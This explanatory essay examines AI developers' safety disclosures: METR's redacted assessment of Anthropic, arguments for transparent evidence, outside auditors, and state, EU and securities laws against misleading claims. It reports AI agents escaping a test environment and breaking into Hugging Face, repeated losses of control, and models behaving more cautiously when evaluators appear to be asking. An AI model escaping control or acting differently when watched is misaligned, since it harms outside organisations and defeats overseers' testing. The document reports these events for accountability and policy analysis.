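Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied to METR's assessment the day it came out. In the statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish explained the redactions by saying that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was investigating. McCandlish called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

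The second reason is stronger here than for a refusal rate, because a chart showing that one technique produced half of the recent gains would tell competitors exactly what to copy. Commercial secrecy and public safety both favoured redaction, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have removed for safety alone. thezvi proposed that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone who doesn't sell models read it.

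Anthropic deserves credit for inviting the investigation and letting METR publish its conclusions. But the news wasn't purely bad for the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might be glad to learn that its models were improving twice as fast.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued that reviewers should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's claims cover every important question about losing control of AI. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence, by forming hypotheses and finding ways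 to test them, as other scientists do.

Cotra calls the goal "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they would have enough of the evidence to form their own view on difficult questions of judgement. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves. Competitors find it hard to exchange such details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they mostly learn from what others publish.
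- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees.
- Other experts could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it did a thorough job or was too friendly.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as its authors could. The acceleration assessment fell well short of this, and METR said in the assessment that it had not achieved evidence transparency.

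Cotra's first benefit and McCandlish's roadmap both involve competitors copying what a company publishes. This makes everyone safer when the company publishes a better way to monitor AI agents, but competitors will also copy a better way to automate research. The argument for openness is therefore strongest for evidence about safeguards and weakest for evidence about speed. But the third benefit applies to both kinds of evidence, and redacting the evidence on speed made METR itself harder to evaluate when its judgement mattered most.

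### Auditors who work inside the company

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

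Two specialists Krywko interviewed for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were unconvinced. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that anyone who reserves the right to redact in a first proposal has already lost on safety. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Both also worry that auditors with a desk and a badge will befriend the people they are supposed to criticise. Yet Chiodo considers access to people more important than access to data, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can't get anything done. An auditor who keeps their distance from the staff may therefore learn much less.

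Anthropic acted on the proposal the following month. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. These terms look better than those for the acceleration assessment, which McCandlish described as separate from the new programme, but much will depend on how Anthropic interprets "certain details".

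More access to a model may not be enough if the model behaves differently with evaluators. Krywko also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator using a company account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

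Auditors also have no agreed standard to follow. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show how audits differ. At the lower end, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the top, the auditor verifies the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Labeling each audit with its level would help readers, who might otherwise treat a review based on a checklist and one interview as equivalent to a top-level audit.

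The US government has so far relied on a voluntary arrangement. Companies signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for all AI, with President Trump on September 29, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before they know which standards to apply. Because the companies hire the auditors, an auditor that wants to keep its contract has a reason to be lenient.

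### How far the reader's trust has to stretch

METR doesn't have that financial incentive. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its work. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But its research relies on access to models and free use of them, which it acknowledges receiving from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors can't replace this access if a company withdraws it. METR therefore needs the public to see it as tough and the companies to see it as reasonable to work with.

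In May, METR called Anthropic's argument inadequate, and in November it called Anthropic's August report an understatement. These disagreements make METR's agreement with Anthropic on other occasions more informative.

METR verified some claims more thoroughly than others. It could test a model's abilities directly, and it could find a flaw in an argument by reading it carefully. In the acceleration assessment, it could also compare several kinds of record, such as test scores, spending and interviews, which would be harder to falsify consistently than a single figure. But Anthropic supplied the records, and two of its researchers spent a lot of time collecting data and doing analysis for METR. Nothing METR has published suggests they did this dishonestly, but if they had, METR might not have been able to tell, just as it could not confirm the estimates of computing power in 2025.

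For those claims, a reader who trusts METR is still indirectly trusting Anthropic. That can be reasonable, since METR asks better questions than most readers could and has less to gain than Anthropic from a flattering answer. Anthropic could reduce the reliance on METR's own judgement by showing the unredacted 100 pages to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms, which would keep the details from competitors. If that evaluator also arrived at a figure of about two, readers would know that the estimate didn't depend on how one team had interpreted ambiguous evidence, although both teams would have worked from data that Anthropic chose to provide.

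## Legal penalties for false or misleading disclosure

A company that gives an outside reviewer bad data risks embarrassment and the loss of a useful relationship. A law can add a fine and give officials the right to see evidence the company would rather keep private. Either one gives readers some reason to believe a claim they can't test. California has had such a law for AI developers since January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027, and the EU has its own. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors also cover AI companies, and the sums at stake are sometimes much larger.

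### What California requires

California's law is known as SB 53, after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to developers that have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10^26 operations of computing. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24, used roughly a thirtieth of that. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish two kinds of document:

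- A framework describing how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The company must follow it, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days with a justification.
- A transparency report on each new or substantially modified model. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

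The report is due by the model's release. Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people had started using it, and a delay like that would now be illegal for any model the law covers. Calling the release experimental might not avoid the deadline, which applies whenever a company lets others use a model, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it.

California's SB 53 bans developers above its computing threshold from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The section on fines mentions only large developers, although the first ban also applies to smaller ones.

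Most claims in a system card fall outside the ban, because "catastrophic" has a narrow meaning. The term covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. A false coding score or training cost would rarely fall under the ban, and neither would OpenAI's mistaken figures for GPT-6 Astra on health questions.

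The hypothetical selective developer, which published its 98% refusal rate in English and hid its 82% rate in Swahili, might face a penalty if its 500 requests were about biological weapons. SB 53 requires the transparency report to list the languages the model supports. If the developer listed Swahili but gave only the 98% figure, the attorney general could argue that the figure was misleading even though it was true. The evasive developer's statement that its model "is generally safe but can make mistakes" is harder to attack as false. That developer would be at greater legal risk under the separate duty to summarise its results.

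### What good faith excuses

SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement only if the company made it in good faith and making it was reasonable at the time. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with weapons, then discovers that its software counted blank answers as refusals and the true figure was 91%. If its engineers had made the usual checks, the exception should protect the company. If they believed the figure but had ignored a colleague's warning about the software, it probably wouldn't, because ignoring the warning was unreasonable. If executives knew about the blank answers, they can't claim good faith.

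This is a sensible rule, since fining honest mistakes would discourage truthful companies from publishing.

But good faith matters much less in SB 53 than in the ethical definition of transparency. Under SB 53, it is only an excuse for a statement that turns out to be materially false or misleading. The law requires certain disclosures whatever the company's motives, but it doesn't require the company to volunteer more, look for bad news, or make its disclosures intelligible. A company that publishes the legal minimum in accurate but impenetrable prose never needs the excuse, yet it fails the ethical standard because it made no real effort to leave readers correctly informed. A candid company is more likely to need the excuse, because it makes more specific statements and some of them will be wrong.

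The text also doesn't specify who has to prove good faith. It doesn't expressly require a company to correct a statement that was reasonable when made and later proved false, and a court would have to decide whether leaving the statement online counts as making it again.

### Records and employees

SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who obtains the original can check whether the stated reason was genuine.

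The rule covers passages that a company redacts, but it doesn't clearly cover evidence that was never in the document, the gap METR noticed in Anthropic's February risk report. Because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, a company can leave out a lot without redacting anything.

Officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The ban on misleading statements isn't limited to public ones, so it should cover a false summary sent in confidence. But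 SB 53 gives the office no right to check the company's account by inspecting the test records or running the model.

Employees are more likely than officials to notice a false statement because some of them ran the tests. SB 53 protects staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

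An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that speaking up contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have made the same decision anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

However, the protection doesn't cover telling a journalist or the public. It also excludes contractors, such as the outside specialists companies hire to test their models by attacking them, though an earlier version of the bill included them. Nor does the new section cover a marketing employee who spots a false sentence in a draft, but California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of SB 53.

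### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and its negotiated amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53, including the ban on misleading statements, the good-faith exception and the five-year rule on redacted material. The main differences are that companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider requiring further disclosures. The bill has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on New York's general law.

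New York also requires large developers to register their owners and contact people. A company that registers false information can be fined $1,000 a day until it corrects the error. The fine is small for such companies, but it gives them a reason to correct errors quickly, which SB 53 doesn't do.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has a similar ban and good-faith exception, but it is the only one of the three state laws to require annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the duty to publish frameworks also begins on January 1, 2028.

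The auditor examines whether the company complies with its framework, so someone outside the company will finally check claims such as "we tested this model as our policy requires." The audit won't necessarily establish that the tests were good. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get the redacted copy, but they would have to ask for the full version, which the company must keep while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

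The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes more sharply between disclosure to the public and disclosure to the regulator. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy use. This includes most of what OpenAI declined to reveal about GPT-4. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for the documentation, and companies that build on the model are entitled to a more limited account of what it can and can't do. The public gets a summary of the training content. Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

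The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, through an API or even the source code. It can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. So the EU's documentation rules mostly penalize deceiving the regulator, while the American state laws also penalize deceiving the public.

| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
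|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, and a report on each model | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
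| Illinois, SB 315 | Frameworks and redacted audit reports from 2028 | Redacted audit reports and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation and access to the model on request | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

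The fines differ greatly in size. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that California counts as large, and about what OpenAI said it was spending every two days to search its own records for incidents. If a lie has a one-in-twenty chance of coming out, a $1 million fine will deter a company that cares only about money when the lie is worth less than about $53,000. For a developer with revenue of €10 billion, the EU's limit would be €300 million.

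### Deceiving customers and investors

American consumer law covers many of the claims that SB 53 leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission can act against any company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, without having to prove that the company intended to mislead. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text, not much better than chance. The settlement required Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any future claims about accuracy.

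The Workado case was fairly easy because outsiders could test the product. A regulator would find it much harder to disprove a figure from a developer's private test of an unreleased model. The regulator would also have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, which may be difficult if the claim is a sentence on page 150 of a system card.

Investors have stronger legal remedies. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic filed an amended registration statement, the document a company needs before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. It told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on observations of current models. The policy counts either an observed or an expected speed-up. Five days before the filing,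 METR had published its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled.

A claim about safety policy carries more legal weight in a registration statement than in a blog post. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in the registration statement once it has taken effect. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The company can be liable even if it was careful, though its directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they were. Buyers who sue can also demand internal documents. If the share price has fallen, the damages could far exceed California's $1 million penalty.

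Much of Anthropic's statement is about the future, which makes it hard to prove false. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. There is no sign that Anthropic's own forecasts contradicted its statement, but if they had, a reader would have been entitled to know. Congress gave forward-looking statements special legal protection, but that protection doesn't cover a company's initial public offering.

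Securities law protects people's money, though, which doesn't always protect their safety. Shareholders can recover only if they have lost money, so a company that understated a danger to the public might never face a shareholder suit if its share price kept rising. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court also held that the main rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure omissions. On that reasoning, the selective developer faces more legal risk from publishing its English figure than it would from publishing nothing.

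### How much of "verify" survived

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required independent audits and let the attorney general ask for unredacted records. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, quotes the report's comparison with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers likewise know more about their models' risks than anyone else, so the experts wanted policymakers and outside specialists to see that information. They also recommended whistleblower protection, incident reports and independent evaluation.

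Anthropic, which supported SB 53, summed up the group's approach in a letter as "trust but verify" and argued that the bill put it into practice through disclosure. It also argued that without a legal requirement, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with competitors that do less. That is a good argument for a legal minimum, even if nobody checks every statement.

But California legislators removed much of the verification to meet objections. In one round of changes, they dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential, and added the good-faith exception. New York also reduced its maximum fines, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the version its legislature passed in 2025. Checking in California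 now depends almost entirely on an employee coming forward or the attorney general opening an investigation.

Three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) shared the bill's aim but still thought it went too far. Their best objection was that a company's revenue doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its models are, and they cited DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. The expert group had also warned against such thresholds. An expensive reporting duty could ruin a startup, which is a reason to require less reporting from it, but a false statement about weapons risk is just as harmful when a small company makes it.

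They also complained that $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error", but the law already ties the size of the fine to the severity of the violation. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations without a penalty. That would be reasonable for a missing web link but not for a false safety claim, because a company could lie until someone noticed and then correct the statement without a fine.

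Their worry about secrecy is harder to dismiss. A state office that collects summaries of the risks inside every leading AI company would be an obvious target for hackers, and the groups doubted that disclosure would make anyone safer unless the summaries were very well protected. They would also have preferred that companies not have to justify redactions, but without a justification readers couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or a bad result.

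### The pull towards vagueness

Liability can make disclosure worse even when it stops people from lying, because it favors vague claims. If the claim "our safeguards blocked 98% of attacks" is false, someone with the records could prove it. "We take a robust approach to safety" carries little legal risk but gives the reader no useful information. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the law's ban on false or misleading statements gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Saying nothing in interviews and blog posts would be even safer than being vague, especially for someone whose view is unpopular.

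This seems right about voluntary statements, since nobody can sue an executive under the ban for declining an interview. It is less of a problem for the documents that SB 53 requires, because a large developer must summarise its results whether or not its lawyers want it to. But the law sets no standard for how precise a summary must be. California asks a company to describe how it "approaches" various tasks, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording is a little harder to satisfy with generalities.

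There is little evidence so far that the threat of penalties has made companies' disclosures vaguer. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 came out eight months after SB 53 took effect and still included unfavourable figures. But this is only one document, and the company may have cut a frank paragraph that outsiders will never know about. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of vagueness by requiring companies to disclose particular facts, such as the number of tests run and the languages covered, instead of relying on penalties for false or misleading statements in what companies choose to disclose.

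### California's suit against OpenAI

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 for a false statement. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months earlier. The closest thing to a test was a lawsuit under older laws.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16. The Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models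 under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

These accusations look much like the ones SB 53 was written for, but the front page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The unfair-competition law forbids "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explains. It doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive, and it has no exception like the one in SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could cost the company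 far more than $1 million.

SB 53 did not cover the break-in itself, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for incidents that could compromise other organisations.

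The investigation also shows how much evidence a state can obtain in practice. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The state says it received little else except public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and it accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on these claims. The public learned the number of cases from the state's complaint but still has no full account of what happened in them.
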